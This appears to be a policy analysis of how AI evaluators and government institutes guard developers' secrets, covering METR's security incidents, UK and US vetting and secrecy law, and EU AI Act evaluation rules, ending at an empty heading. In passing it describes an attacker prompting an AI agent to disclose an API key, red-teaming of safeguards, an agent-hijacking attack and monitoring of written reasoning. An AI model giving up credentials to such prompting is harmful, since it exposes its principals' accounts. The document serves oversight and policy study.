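| Generic model access | Unpublished results on public models, and keys for using those models | Attackers stole a key in March; a bug exposed unpublished results in May |
| Sensitive model access | Output from private models, hidden reasoning, and keys to unreleased models or models without their usual safeguards | The May bug also exposed some output; METR believes the attackers did not reach it |
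| Highly sensitive information | Architectures, training processes, release dates and internal incidents | No access that METR knows of |

The March theft began with a researcher who had no access to the two most sensitive classes. The researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server, which was open to the internet but behind a login page. AI had written much of the application, and a flaw in it silently turned the login off. The server held an API key, a code that lets software use a company's models and charges the use to an account. METR suspects that the attacker found the site by searching lists of newly registered web addresses for words associated with AI agents.

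The attacker then prompted one of the agents to reveal the key and used it for three weeks, consuming credits worth about $600,000. METR lost no money because the developer had provided the credits for free, but that was also one reason nobody noticed, since there was no bill and no spending limit on the key. METR's evaluations also run models so heavily that staff were used to odd error messages.

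METR eventually traced the unusual use to the server, revoked the researcher's access, replaced the exposed keys and told the developer. Calif, its security consultant, confirmed METR's findings and made its own assessment. METR has since tightened its rules on keeping its data or keys on personal equipment, and researchers now need a security review before they put an application online.

Separating sensitive work from ordinary research limited the damage here, because the stolen key gave access only to models that anyone can pay to use. The three weeks are more worrying, because a thief may need only one download to copy a file of reward functions, which would leave less of a trail than heavy use of a model. METR has expanded its monitoring of databases and keys, which should make such a download easier to spot, but outsiders cannot yet judge how well the monitoring works.

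In May, someone tipped METR off that hackers were targeting it. The hackers appeared to want money and may have been looking for access to frontier models. They tried stolen passwords, sent staff phishing messages and used AI agents to search METR's public systems for weaknesses. Around the same time, METR had accidentally left one of its databases open to queries through the website where it publishes transcripts. The database was meant to hold only results from non-sensitive models, but it also contained some output from sensitive ones. METR took the site offline soon after the tip-off, then restored it a few days later without noticing the bug. An independent security researcher eventually found and reported the bug, and METR paid a reward.

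The hackers had probed this tool in passing, but METR found no sign that they discovered the bug or reached any unpublished data. To get the sensitive transcripts, they would have had to find and exploit the bug, then identify and download the right files without triggering an error message. METR considers that highly unlikely. Its reasoning is persuasive, though METR also has the most to lose from a different conclusion.

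For a developer considering sharing a training recipe, the misfiled data is probably a greater concern than the hackers. Information barriers work only if material is on the correct side of them, and this data was not. If someone had misfiled training logs in the same way, anyone who found the bug could have read part of a recipe. The hackers also seem to have wanted something they could sell quickly, while a state that wanted a recipe could spend much longer looking.

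METR has since moved its public websites onto separate systems, so that a mistake there should not expose internal data. It also hired a head of security and planned to add a full-time security engineer. Before publishing the August account, it showed the text to several of the AI companies it works with and made minor wording changes. Still, it disclosed its near misses in detail, including the embarrassing restoration of the faulty tool. Such disclosure makes an organisation easier to trust with secrets than one whose record looks clean because outsiders cannot see it.

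### Private reports before a public one

METR also has to publish findings based on the secrets it holds. According to *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, its earliest evaluations, pilots with GPT-4 and Claude, took place entirely under NDAs, and METR could not tell anyone outside the companies what it had found.

By 2026 METR had negotiated a compromise. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and to non-public information about what the models could do and how staff used and monitored them.

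METR first wrote a private report for each company. The company then decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and could have facts removed or made anonymous. METR wrote the public report only after that. Its law firm, Neal & Leroy (2026), says the public report is more than 300 pages long. The companies saw a draft a week before the planned publication date and could comment on it. METR made small corrections and additions, but the companies had no right to approve the report as a whole.

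This procedure separates control over facts from control over conclusions, which is roughly what an inspection of training needs. In its *Progress Report* (2026), for example, METR used confidential information about architecture to conclude that no participating company's most capable model could carry out long chains of step-by-step reasoning without writing them down. This conclusion matters for safety because people and monitoring software can read written reasoning, but it gives a competitor very little help in building the model. An inspector enforcing a ban on training agents could similarly report that no environment allowed more than one step, without revealing the tasks.

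METR considered the incentives that the companies' training processes created, but some of its evidence about training was weaker than its evidence about models. For instance, the progress report lists statements that the companies had not deliberately trained their models' reasoning to look readable. Under a no-agents rule, an inspector would have to check such statements against the code and logs.

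The pilot also allowed a company to withdraw silently, for any reason, until it approved its non-public information for release. This would defeat an inspection for forbidden training, because a developer that saw evidence of such training in its private report could have left without the public knowing it had taken part. All four companies stayed. METR acknowledges that it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability, and says it allowed withdrawal partly to protect its working relationships with companies.

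The same concern affected what METR wrote. It contested redactions only when it had fairly strong reasons, avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. METR said that, except where the report noted otherwise, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. These compromises are understandable in a voluntary pilot, but an inspector with a legal right of access would not need to make them.

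### Payment and the AEF-1 standard

METR takes no payment for risk assessments, according to its *Featured Research*. It relies on donations, plus a small amount of income from a contract to advise the European AI Office. It does not accept money from AI companies, or any donation made by their employees or at their direction. If METR cannot remove a conflict of interest, it promises to disclose it in the relevant assessment.

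METR does accept free use of models, both for evaluations and for its own research and engineering. The March theft gives a sense of how much that access can be worth. A company that pays METR nothing could still set back its research and engineering by withdrawing free access. Barnes has conceded that METR is "not immune from conflicting incentives".

Apollo Research, which also works inside OpenAI, generally asks to be paid at market rates. It argues that evaluation should develop like larger, established industries, where such payment is normal. Apollo refuses fees that depend on its findings, and it refuses grants or investments from the companies it evaluates. It also keeps people with a financial interest in a company off that company's evaluation. These rules address the most obvious conflicts, but Apollo could still lose income if an unhappy client went elsewhere.

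The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of independent evaluation organisations, has tried to settle which of these arrangements count as independent. At its public launch, advertised in Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum* with a METR researcher among the speakers, it planned to release a standard for independent evaluations. The forum's standard is called AEF-1. SecureBio, which helped to write it, has explained how it meets the standard's main requirements:

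- **Access:** SecureBio asks for versions of a model without safety filters. If its access was too limited for a sound assessment, it tells readers.
- **Conflicts of interest:** It may charge companies for the cost of an assessment, but payment never depends on the results. It discloses its funding and gives developers no control over its work.
- **Control of the analysis:** It chooses the methods and writes its own public reports. Developers see them in advance only to identify confidential business information.
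- **Redactions:** Developers cannot remove a result because it is unfavourable, and SecureBio indicates whether redactions materially affect its conclusions.

METR's refusal of payment goes further than this. AEF-1 would be a sensible minimum for inspectors of training, because it protects the developer's secrets without letting the developer suppress a verdict. But the requirements SecureBio describes cover the assessment and the report, not how an evaluator should vet its staff or where those staff may work afterwards. Evaluators also adopt the standard voluntarily, whereas an outside accreditation body would grant an auditor's status and could withdraw it.

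### What METR could pay if a recipe leaked

METR's funding has grown quickly. In October 2024, it announced about $17 million in *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). In August 2026, its *Updates* page reported commitments of around $71 million over the previous six months. A claim the size of the March theft would use less than 1% of that $71 million.

A leaked recipe could cost far more. Anthropic reportedly discussed spending over $1 billion in a year on reinforcement-learning environments alone. If a leak saved a rival a tenth of that, a claim for $100 million would exceed the $71 million METR raised in those six months. Much of that money would also be unavailable, because some of the commitments may not have arrived yet and donors made them for research and investigations. METR would probably have to stop most of its work well before it had compensated the developer.

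Lawyers call a defendant in this position judgment-proof because it cannot pay the damages a court might award. Raising METR's liability from $100 million to $1 billion would therefore do almost nothing to make it more careful. It might do harm if the prospect of ruin led METR to decline the most sensitive inspections. Neither METR's summary of its 2026 pilot nor Neal & Leroy's announcement mentions who would pay for a leak, so the companies may have accepted most of that risk.

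The risk of losing access already gives METR a stronger reason to be careful. Its assessments depend on companies sharing models and information, and after a serious leak other developers would probably refuse. That risk deters the organisation, but it deters a researcher who has already accepted a job at a rival developer much less. A developer that insisted on full compensation for a leak would need an insurer or a government to cover METR's liability, or would need to choose a much larger evaluator such as Accenture, which has the commercial ties that METR avoids.

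## Government institutes in the UK and US: clearances, secrecy duties and rules for leavers

Unlike METR, governments can put inspectors through a national vetting system before giving them access to a developer's secrets, and can prosecute those who leak them. But they built both tools mainly to guard state secrets, and neither does much about an inspector who leaves to work for one of the developer's rivals.

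The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. The Trump administration recently renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but most documents about its work use the old name. Neither institute has a legal right to inspect a developer, so each sees only what companies agree to show it.

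### What developers have shown the two institutes

AISI has had unusually close access to OpenAI's safeguards. From May 2025, its staff tried to bypass the protections against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), they received unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, models with some guardrails removed, internal policy guidance, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse. OpenAI also switched off some protections so AISI could test others separately. The work produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. AISI has confirmed that Anthropic also gave it in-depth access, including non-public tools and details of safeguards.

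*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the AI Security Institute's account of its first year, lists the access the institute (AISI) considers important: models without safety training, the ability to turn safeguards off, fine-tuning, and regular technical discussions with the developer's staff. The list does not include the training recipe, and AISI has not made access to one a condition of good testing. The listed access suits tests of a finished model better than checks on how the developer trained it.

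CAISI's first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, date from August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google Microsoft and xAI*. CAISI and AISI then had a limited period to test OpenAI's o1 model before its December release. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and a renegotiation of the earlier ones. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. Developers often gave it versions with reduced or no safeguards. The announcement mentions information-sharing but not training data, environments or reward functions.

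CAISI has handled at least one valuable secret well. In July 2025 it found two previously unknown vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent and combined them with a method of hijacking AI agents. The resulting attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker take over a user's session and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI reported it immediately, and OpenAI fixed it within one business day. This is good evidence of responsible conduct, but CAISI had to keep the secret only briefly, whereas a training recipe could stay valuable for many months.

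The institutes differ in how widely they share such material. AISI divides its staff into groups with named lists and gives people access only if their role requires it. It gives each main AI company and each pre-release test its own code name. CAISI may bring in evaluators from across the government and gets regular feedback from an interagency group of experts, the TRAINS Taskforce. This gives it expertise that a small institute could not employ itself, but more people in more agencies could leak the material.

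CAISI's position within government has also become less settled. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press report, cites two former officials who say CAISI officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. CAISI has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its research. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute CAISI's findings. Developers also have reason to worry about confidentiality, because informal reporting makes it harder to know who has seen which information.

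### What a security clearance investigates

A security clearance is a government's decision that a person may see secret material. In the UK, checks on staff get more intrusive as access becomes more sensitive:

| UK check | What investigators examine | UK residence normally expected |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline Personnel Security Standard | Identity, right to work, recent employment, unspent convictions | No fixed period |
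| Counter-Terrorist Check | Also spent convictions and Security Service records | 3 years |
| Security Check | Also credit and financial history | 5 years |
| Developed Vetting | Also a detailed interview, referees and a fuller review of finances | 10 years |

In its job advertisements, AISI has required the baseline check and strongly preferred people eligible for a Counter-Terrorist Check, though some posts need a higher clearance. An AISI evaluator could therefore start work without anyone examining their finances, even though debt is a classic motive for selling secrets. A Security Check would be a sensible minimum for anyone who reads a developer's reward functions.

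CAISI's agreements allow testing in classified environments, and staff who work with classified material need a clearance. US officials judge applicants against 13 published guidelines. They look for foreign relatives or business interests that could expose someone to pressure, as well as unpaid debts, crime, drug use and dishonesty, including lies on the application form. One guideline covers outside work that conflicts with a person's security duties while they hold the clearance, but a wish to work for a rival AI company would not count against an applicant. That is reasonable, since the ambition is lawful and many good candidates share it.

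Vetting also sometimes fails to screen out people who leak secrets. Jack Teixeira, a member of the US Air National Guard, held a top-secret clearance when he posted classified documents on the chat platform Discord. A court sentenced him to 15 years in prison in 2024.

A 2004 US law set a target of deciding the fastest 90% of clearance cases in 60 days on average, but in 2024 top-secret cases took more than six months on average. An evaluator who had to wait that long could miss several model releases. Granting temporary access or using evaluators who already hold a clearance can shorten the delay, but these evaluators are less likely to have recent experience of frontier AI training.

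The larger drawback of requiring clearances is probably the loss of skilled inspectors. Normally only US citizens can hold a US clearance, with narrow exceptions for foreigners who have rare skills. The UK has no general citizenship requirement for vetting, but a researcher who moved to London last year would usually fall short of the three years of UK residence expected for a Counter-Terrorist Check. Developers employ foreign researchers on the same training runs that an inspector would examine, so excluding foreign inspectors makes little sense unless the inspection also involves state secrets.

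Clearances are therefore most useful against spies and people whom a foreign government could pressure. They seem worth requiring for the few inspectors who would see a whole training recipe or need classified intelligence to interpret what they find. For everyone else, a criminal record check, a financial check and a declaration of interests would cover much of the same risk in less time.

### Criminal penalties for officials who disclose

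The main US safeguard is the Trade Secrets Act (18 U.S.C. 1905), which makes it a crime for federal officers and employees to disclose, without legal authority, trade secrets and similar business information they learned through their work. The maximum sentence is one year in prison and a fine, and a convicted official must also be dismissed. The duty falls on the individual, whereas in the contract terms OpenAI published in 2025, the testing organisation promised secrecy.

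The Act is much weaker against residual knowledge. It applies to a person "being an officer or employee of the United States", so it is doubtful whether it covers a former official who reveals a secret at a new job. It also punishes disclosure but not use, so someone who applied a secret without revealing it would have a good defence. It doesn't cover most contractors either, although academics formally loaned to an agency under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act count as employees.

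Prosecutors have rarely used the Act. One of the few cases to reach an appeal court, *United States v. Wallington* (1989), involved a customs officer who had passed on information from background checks, not industrial secrets. The Supreme Court decided in *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979) that companies cannot sue under the Act when an agency discloses their secrets. A developer would have to challenge the agency's decision under administrative law or rely on the trade-secret laws that apply to everyone.

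The UK has no general equivalent. Some British regulators have secrecy laws of their own. For example, an official who discloses company information without authority after a competition inquiry can face up to two years in prison under the Enterprise Act 2002. But Parliament did not create AISI by statute and has given it no such offence. Prosecutors would have to fit a leak from AISI under laws written for other purposes:

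| Law | Maximum prison sentence | Would it cover a leak to a rival company? | Does it bind former officials? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Trade Secrets Act | 1 year | Yes | Doubtful |
| US Espionage Act (18 U.S.C. 793) | 10 years | Only for national defence information | Yes |
| UK Official Secrets Act 1989 | 2 years | Only in categories such as defence, intelligence and international relations | Yes |
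| UK National Security Act 2023, section 2 | 14 years | Only if the person acted for a foreign power | Yes |
| UK misconduct in public office | Life, under the common law | Possibly, if the abuse of office was serious | Only for conduct while in office |

Misconduct in public office is the most realistic charge against a serving AISI official who sold a recipe to a company. In 2015 a British court sentenced a Ministry of Defence official to a year in prison for selling stories to *The Sun*. The offence is notoriously vague, and in September 2025 the government introduced a bill to replace it with statutory offences. A former official who only remembers how a developer trained its model faces little risk under any of the UK laws in the table, unless the information falls into a protected category or they are working for a foreign state. The Civil Service Code requires former officials to keep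 official information secret, but it carries no criminal penalty.

The US government could make the heavier penalties apply by classifying an inspector's report. It can classify only information that it owns, produces or controls, so a training recipe that stayed on the developer's computers would not normally qualify, but an official report describing the recipe might. Classifying the report would give the developer stronger protection, but it would also keep the report from the public and from any inspector without a clearance. It would therefore be a poor default for checking compliance with a rule such as a ban on training agents.

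A developer would also want to know who would compensate it for a leak. METR could not cover the loss of a frontier training recipe, but a government could, and in the US it might have to. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court treated trade secrets that a company had submitted to a regulator as property, so the government may owe compensation if it promises to keep such secrets and then discloses them. The developer's claim would be stronger if an agency decided to publish the secrets than if a rogue employee leaked them, because the government could answer that it never authorised the leak.

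### Shares, job offers and the next employer

US law guards more firmly against inspectors going easy on a company than against their leaking its secrets. Under 18 U.S.C. 208, officials may not take part personally and substantially in a matter that affects their own financial interests or those of a spouse, a minor child or a company with which they are negotiating a job. So a CAISI evaluator who begins job talks with OpenAI has to stop working on OpenAI's models. The maximum penalty is one year in prison, or five if the breach was wilful.

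An official can usually work on a case about a specific company while owning up to $15,000 of publicly traded shares in the companies the case affects. This exemption does not cover unlisted shares, which AI developers have often given staff as part of their pay. A researcher who joins CAISI from such a developer would have to sell the shares, get a waiver or stay off the developer's case. If the shares are hard to sell, CAISI may end up with an expert who cannot work on the models they know best.

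British civil servants must declare shareholdings, their own or their close family's, if they could use their official position to benefit those holdings. They must then follow any instruction to sell or otherwise manage them. This lets a department respond case by case, but a breach is normally a disciplinary matter. Both countries' rules on job offers and shares depend heavily on honest disclosure, since a manager will seldom know about an informal conversation with a recruiter.

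18 U.S.C. 207 mainly restricts whom former officials may represent before the government. For example, if a CAISI evaluator tests an Anthropic model and then joins OpenAI, the evaluator may never try to influence the government on OpenAI's behalf in that matter. The ban lasts two years for matters that were only under the evaluator's official responsibility during their last year in the job. Senior officials must also wait a year before they lobby their old agency on anything.

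But Section 207 does not prohibit the evaluator from starting at OpenAI the next day and working on training its models. It even has an exception for former officials who give the government purely scientific or technical information under agreed procedures. Congress wrote the law to stop people from exploiting their connections in government, so it does little to protect Anthropic from OpenAI.

The UK's business appointment rules address the problem more directly. The most senior officials need approval for outside jobs for two years after they leave. More junior staff usually have to apply only if their case meets certain criteria, and generally for one year. One criterion is past access to commercially sensitive information about the new employer's competitors. An AISI evaluator who had studied Anthropic's safeguards and wanted to join OpenAI would meet it. The department could impose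 a waiting period, or approve the move on condition that the evaluator did not use privileged information.

In October 2025 the UK government closed the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments, which had advised on the jobs that ministers and the most senior civil servants took after leaving. Critics had considered it powerless. The Civil Service Commission took over its work on senior civil servants, and the prime minister's independent adviser on ministerial standards took over its work on ministers. Departments still decide most cases below the top grades, where nearly all evaluators would fall. The reform also introduced a possible financial penalty, repayment of severance pay, but only for ministers.

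The rules are weakest on enforcement. They carry no criminal penalty, and a department has little power over someone who has left and no longer wants a government job. It also has a reason to be lenient, because long waits would make it harder for AISI to recruit. Still, a department that knows which companies' secrets an evaluator has seen can at least impose a wait based on them. US law gives CAISI no comparable power over an ordinary evaluator's next job.

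### The secret US framework for pre-release review

The US government now has separate rules for seeing models before their release, and it refuses to publish them. They stem from an executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (Executive Office of the President, 2026), which gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, based on their ability to carry out advanced cyber operations. Access can last for up to 30 days before the developer releases the model to other trusted partners.

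In principle, the order addresses most of a developer's fears about leaks. Access must come with appropriate requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. The limit on use matters because a government could exploit a secret without passing it to a competitor. But the order leaves the details to the framework, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials need a clearance, how long they must keep secrets, or whether they may join a rival immediately after leaving. The order also covers access to models but does not mention training recipes.

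Officials finished the framework around 1 August and briefed a handful of companies. According to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*, they told the companies it would not be made public. In *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, Gold (2026) reports that the administration generally left smaller and open-source developers out of these conversations. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the result a "de facto licensing regime". The order expressly rules out mandatory licensing, but outsiders cannot check how voluntary the reviews are without seeing the framework's terms.

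More than two dozen organisations from the left and right made a similar objection in a letter to the president on 9 September. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and its co-signatories accepted that confidentiality or national security might justify withholding some parts of the framework, but argued that the government had a duty to disclose its standards, requirements, structure and operational details. They also warned that rules known only to the largest companies could entrench those companies.

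Protect Democracy, a non-profit, had already sued for the documents on 1 September. It does not trust the administration to apply secret rules fairly. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, accuses the administration of retaliating against AI companies that set limits on the use of their technology. This is a litigant's account, but a developer that expects to quarrel with the government has reason to fear what officials might do with secrets they learn during an inspection, even if none of them leaks.

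The White House replied that parts of the evaluation legitimately had to stay secret and that national security tests could contain classified information. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations* also quotes a spokesperson as saying that being unclassified "doesn’t mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

On 30 October the US government told Protect Democracy that it was withholding all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the accompanying index. One record is the framework, a seven-page document dated 31 July. Another 28 are messages to AI companies identifying the partners cleared for early access to a model, information the government says it derived from confidential customer lists. The government cited exemptions for national security, confidential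 business information and internal deliberations, among others, and said it could not reasonably separate out any part for release.

There is a strong case for withholding the customer lists, which are the companies' own business secrets. Publishing details of the cyber tests could help developers prepare for them or attackers find weaknesses. But the whole framework seems unlikely to need the same protection. Publishing a rule that evaluators must have a financial check, or wait six months before joining another developer, would barely help an attacker. It would let a smaller developer that missed the briefings judge whether its secrets would be safe before it handed over a model.

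## Outside and academic experts under the EU AI Act

Unlike the US government, the European Union has published its rules for examining AI models, and it can compel developers to cooperate. Its inspectors can come from outside government, including universities. The rules cover in some detail experts' ties to developers before and during an evaluation, but they do not restrict where experts work afterwards.

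### What the Commission can demand

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the AI Act for general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. Under *Article 92* of the Act, the Office can evaluate a model to check whether its developer is complying, if the information it has already requested is insufficient. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, meaning risks serious enough to matter across the EU, particularly after an alert from its scientific panel. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out either kind of evaluation and can request technical access to the model, including source code. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026).

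The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, lets the Commission request access to a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and the infrastructure that hosts it, as well as the ability to inspect and change the system's state during use. This access can be as broad as that of the developer's own employees. Anthropic gave METR roughly the access its own risk assessors have, but withheld the model's architecture. The Commission could also insist on seeing the architecture if the evaluation required it.

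It is less clear whether an expert could see the whole training recipe. The regulation's list of possible access does not mention training data, reward functions or reinforcement-learning environments. Employee-level access would seem to include them, and the Commission can request documents separately. But the Commission's power is to access "the general-purpose AI model", and a developer might argue that a training environment is not part of the model. The access must also suit the purpose of the evaluation, and the Act does not forbid training an agent. Legislators would have to pass a no-agents rule before EU experts could enforce it, and the rule should name the training materials that experts may inspect.

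The Commission published a draft of the regulation in March 2026, and industry groups objected to how much access it gave evaluators. BSA (2026), a software trade association whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, wanted the Commission to remove access to source code and model weights, as well as employee-level access. It argued that anyone with the weights can retrain the model for another use, and that evaluators could instead work through a monitored interface or on secure hardware. That is reasonable for many tests of a finished model, but it would not be enough for inspecting training, because an evaluator cannot reliably tell from a model's answers which reward functions were used to train it. The Commission kept all three kinds of access.

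The dispute over logs is harder to settle. The Commission can order a developer to stop logging what evaluators do, as far as the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality require. Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, welcomed this on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risks, arguing that a developer could otherwise watch the tests and adapt the model's behaviour. BSA replied that without logs a developer cannot verify that evaluators used their access only for the stated purpose. CCIA Europe (2026), a trade association for computer and internet companies, added that switching off logs could conflict with the Act's own cybersecurity requirements.

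Both concerns are legitimate. If a rival obtained a developer's reward functions, the developer would want to know which evaluators had accessed them. The regulation allows, but does not require, the Commission to keep the logs itself during the evaluation and release them afterwards. Doing so would protect the tests and preserve the evidence.

### Who counts as independent

Experts who carry out an evaluation must have relevant expertise, be independent of any AI developer, and be able to work diligently, accurately and objectively. To judge independence, the Commission considers whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer, has earlier been appointed as an evaluator, or has had contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months. The Commission weighs these factors, so a recent contract does not automatically disqualify an expert.

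The draft was looser than the final version. According to PPC Land, it covered contracts with "the provider" over the previous 12 months, while the final version covers "at least" 12 months and includes other providers. Uuk objected that experts can have ties other than formal contracts, such as depending on a developer for research funding or computing access, or sitting on its advisory board. He noted that the EU's medicines and food safety agencies look back further, three and five years respectively.

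Uuk did not simply ask for stricter rules, however. Because so few people are qualified, he proposed that until August 2028 experts should be able to come straight from an AI developer. After that, a conflict of interest with any developer in the previous 12 months would exclude them. He also wanted a 12-month ban, from the start, on evaluators taking jobs with developers after their appointment. The Commission adopted some of the critics' requests:

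| Request | Made by | Adopted regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Public declarations of interest | Uuk | Experts must make a declaration, but the regulation does not require publication |
| Removal of experts who lose their independence | Uuk | The Commission may end the appointment but does not have to |
| 12-month ban on joining a developer afterwards | Uuk | Not adopted |
| Right to object to an expert | CCIA Europe | Developers can submit reasoned observations |
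| Mandatory, verified security protocols | CCIA Europe | The Commission must assess an expert's security, and experts must commit to maintaining it |
| Limits on one expert evaluating several rivals | CCIA Europe | Still allowed, though earlier appointments count in judging independence |

CCIA Europe argued for a right to object because a developer may know things the Commission does not, such as an expert's ties to a competitor. Under the final text, the Commission can end an appointment if a developer's observations "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert fails the criteria. That standard is hard to meet, but leaving the decision with the Commission seems right, because a veto like the one OpenAI has over many of its assessors could keep out critics.

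Uuk justified the 12-month ban as a remedy for leniency, but it would also have given a developer's secrets time to become outdated. Without the ban, an expert can finish evaluating one developer's model and start work at another developer the following week.

The regulation is stricter with people who work for the developer's defence. If the Commission is preparing a fine, the developer's outside lawyers and technical experts can read unredacted documents from the case file, which may contain other companies' secrets. If any of them take a job with the developer or a company in the same market during the investigation or within three years of its end, they must promptly inform the Commission. They must also give assurances that they no longer have the documents and will keep the contents secret.

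An evaluator who has read the source code has no such duty. The Commission could extend the three-year notice to evaluators with little effect on recruitment, because it would not stop anyone from taking a job. If a secret later surfaced, the Commission would at least know where the evaluator had gone.

#### Evaluators whom developers hire

These rules cover only experts whom the Commission appoints. Developers also hire evaluators under the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, and the AI Office has been working on separate requirements for them. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), published in June, invited specialists to an online workshop, planned for mid-July, on how independent and qualified evaluation organisations should be. It sought people with a record of high-quality evaluations or of influential policy work on them. It expressly excluded the requirements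 for the scientific panel and for the Commission's own experts.

Having two standards of independence makes some sense, because a developer chooses and usually pays its evaluators. The case for two standards of secrecy is weaker, since a leaked reward function does the same damage whoever appointed the person who leaked it. The AI Office could also set rules on staff vetting and later employment, neither of which SecureBio's account of the voluntary standard AEF-1 mentions.

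### What happens to an expert who leaks

Article 78 of the Act puts a duty of confidentiality on the Commission and on "any other natural or legal person involved" in applying it. The text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 78*, protects trade secrets and source code in particular. The duty therefore binds experts personally, as well as any assistants who help with an evaluation. The article makes an exception for cases covered by Article 5 of the EU's Trade Secrets Directive, which include revealing wrongdoing to protect the public interest, so an expert who exposed illegal conduct by a developer might have a defence.

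Evaluators must also comply with Article 339 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which forbids EU officials to disclose information covered by professional secrecy, even after they leave their posts. The Commission's regulation extends this duty to outside experts. The duty is useful protection against disclosure by former evaluators but, like the US Trade Secrets Act, Article 339 does not mention using the information.

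CCIA Europe asked for a strict duty to delete data when an expert's contract ends. The final regulation partly meets this request by applying Article 78(2) to experts. That paragraph requires authorities to protect the data they collect and delete it once they no longer need it.

The penalties are much weaker than the duties. The Commission can end the appointment of an evaluator who fails to protect confidential information. For members of the scientific panel, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) allows "all appropriate measures" but names only dismissal. Neither regulation sets a fine or prison sentence for an expert, and the fines for breaking the Act's rules on general-purpose models apply to developers.

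Dismissal would embarrass a professor but would have no effect on an expert who had already left. Any heavier penalty would have to come from national law, through a developer's claim for misuse of trade secrets or, where the country has a suitable offence, a criminal charge. Two experts who leaked the same file could therefore face quite different consequences depending on where they lived. A developer sharing its training recipe would have good reason to want an EU-wide penalty, or at least a contract with each expert that specified damages.

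### How the Commission chose its scientific panel

The scientific panel is the best example of how the EU vets academics. The Commission invited applications between June and September 2025 and announced 60 members on 1 June 2026. They serve renewable two-year terms. Most work in academia, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. The University of Cambridge's *CFI members EU scientific panel* lists several current and former Cambridge researchers, including the panel's chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh. The panel mainly warns the AI Office about systemic risks and advises it on how to classify and evaluate models. In October it held a special meeting about incidents in which developers lost control of their models.

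Applicants needed a doctorate or equivalent experience, as well as expertise in at least one relevant area, such as testing models, protecting them from theft or measuring the computing power used in training. At least four-fifths of the members must be nationals of EU countries or of Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway, with no more than three from any one country. The rest can come from elsewhere, and the panel includes American and Canadian members.

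The European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) barred anyone who was working for an AI developer, or had a contract with one, at the time of applying or during their term. Applicants also had to complete a declaration of interests, which the Commission publishes for those it appoints. The form asks about:

- jobs, consultancies, unpaid posts and advisory roles in the past five years;
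- research support in the same period, whether it went to the applicant or to their institution;
- current investments of more than €10,000 in a relevant company, or at least 5% of its voting rights;
- patents and other intellectual property that the panel's work might affect;
- relevant interests of the applicant's spouse, children and parents.

Commission staff decide whether an applicant's declared interest amounts to a conflict. If it does, they can reject the applicant or restrict what they do on the panel. A member with a grant from one developer might, for example, have to stay out of meetings and votes about that company. This flexibility is useful because a strict ban would exclude many of the best candidates. Publishing the declarations lets outsiders check whether the Commission has been too lenient.

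This vetting focuses much more on independence than on trustworthiness with secrets. The AI Office checks public information, such as an applicant's publications, for signs of a conflict of interest. The call does not mention checks of criminal records or personal finances, which governments use in security clearances, so an applicant with large debts could pass. Members sign a declaration of confidentiality and must follow the Commission's rules for classified and sensitive information.

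The Commission compensates partly by limiting what members can see. A member who leads a task, called a rapporteur, needs the support of a third of the panel to ask a developer for non-public information. The AI Office then decides whether the request is necessary and proportionate. If it agrees, only the rapporteur and up to two contributors, out of 60 members, can read the material, and they must first explain how they will protect it. The AI Office can refuse if it foresees a risk to security or confidentiality. This is similar to METR's practice of restricting secrets to a project team.

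The Commission can also appoint panel members directly as evaluators under Article 92, without a further call. CCIA Europe objected that this could compromise their impartiality, because the panel's alerts can trigger an evaluation. An expert who has publicly warned about a model may be reluctant to conclude that it is safe. Under its rules for the panel, the Commission takes a member off a current panel task if an evaluation could affect their impartiality in that task. This protects the panel's work but not the evaluation. The Commission could protect both by keeping whoever prepared an alert out of the evaluation that follows.

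### Academics as inspectors of training

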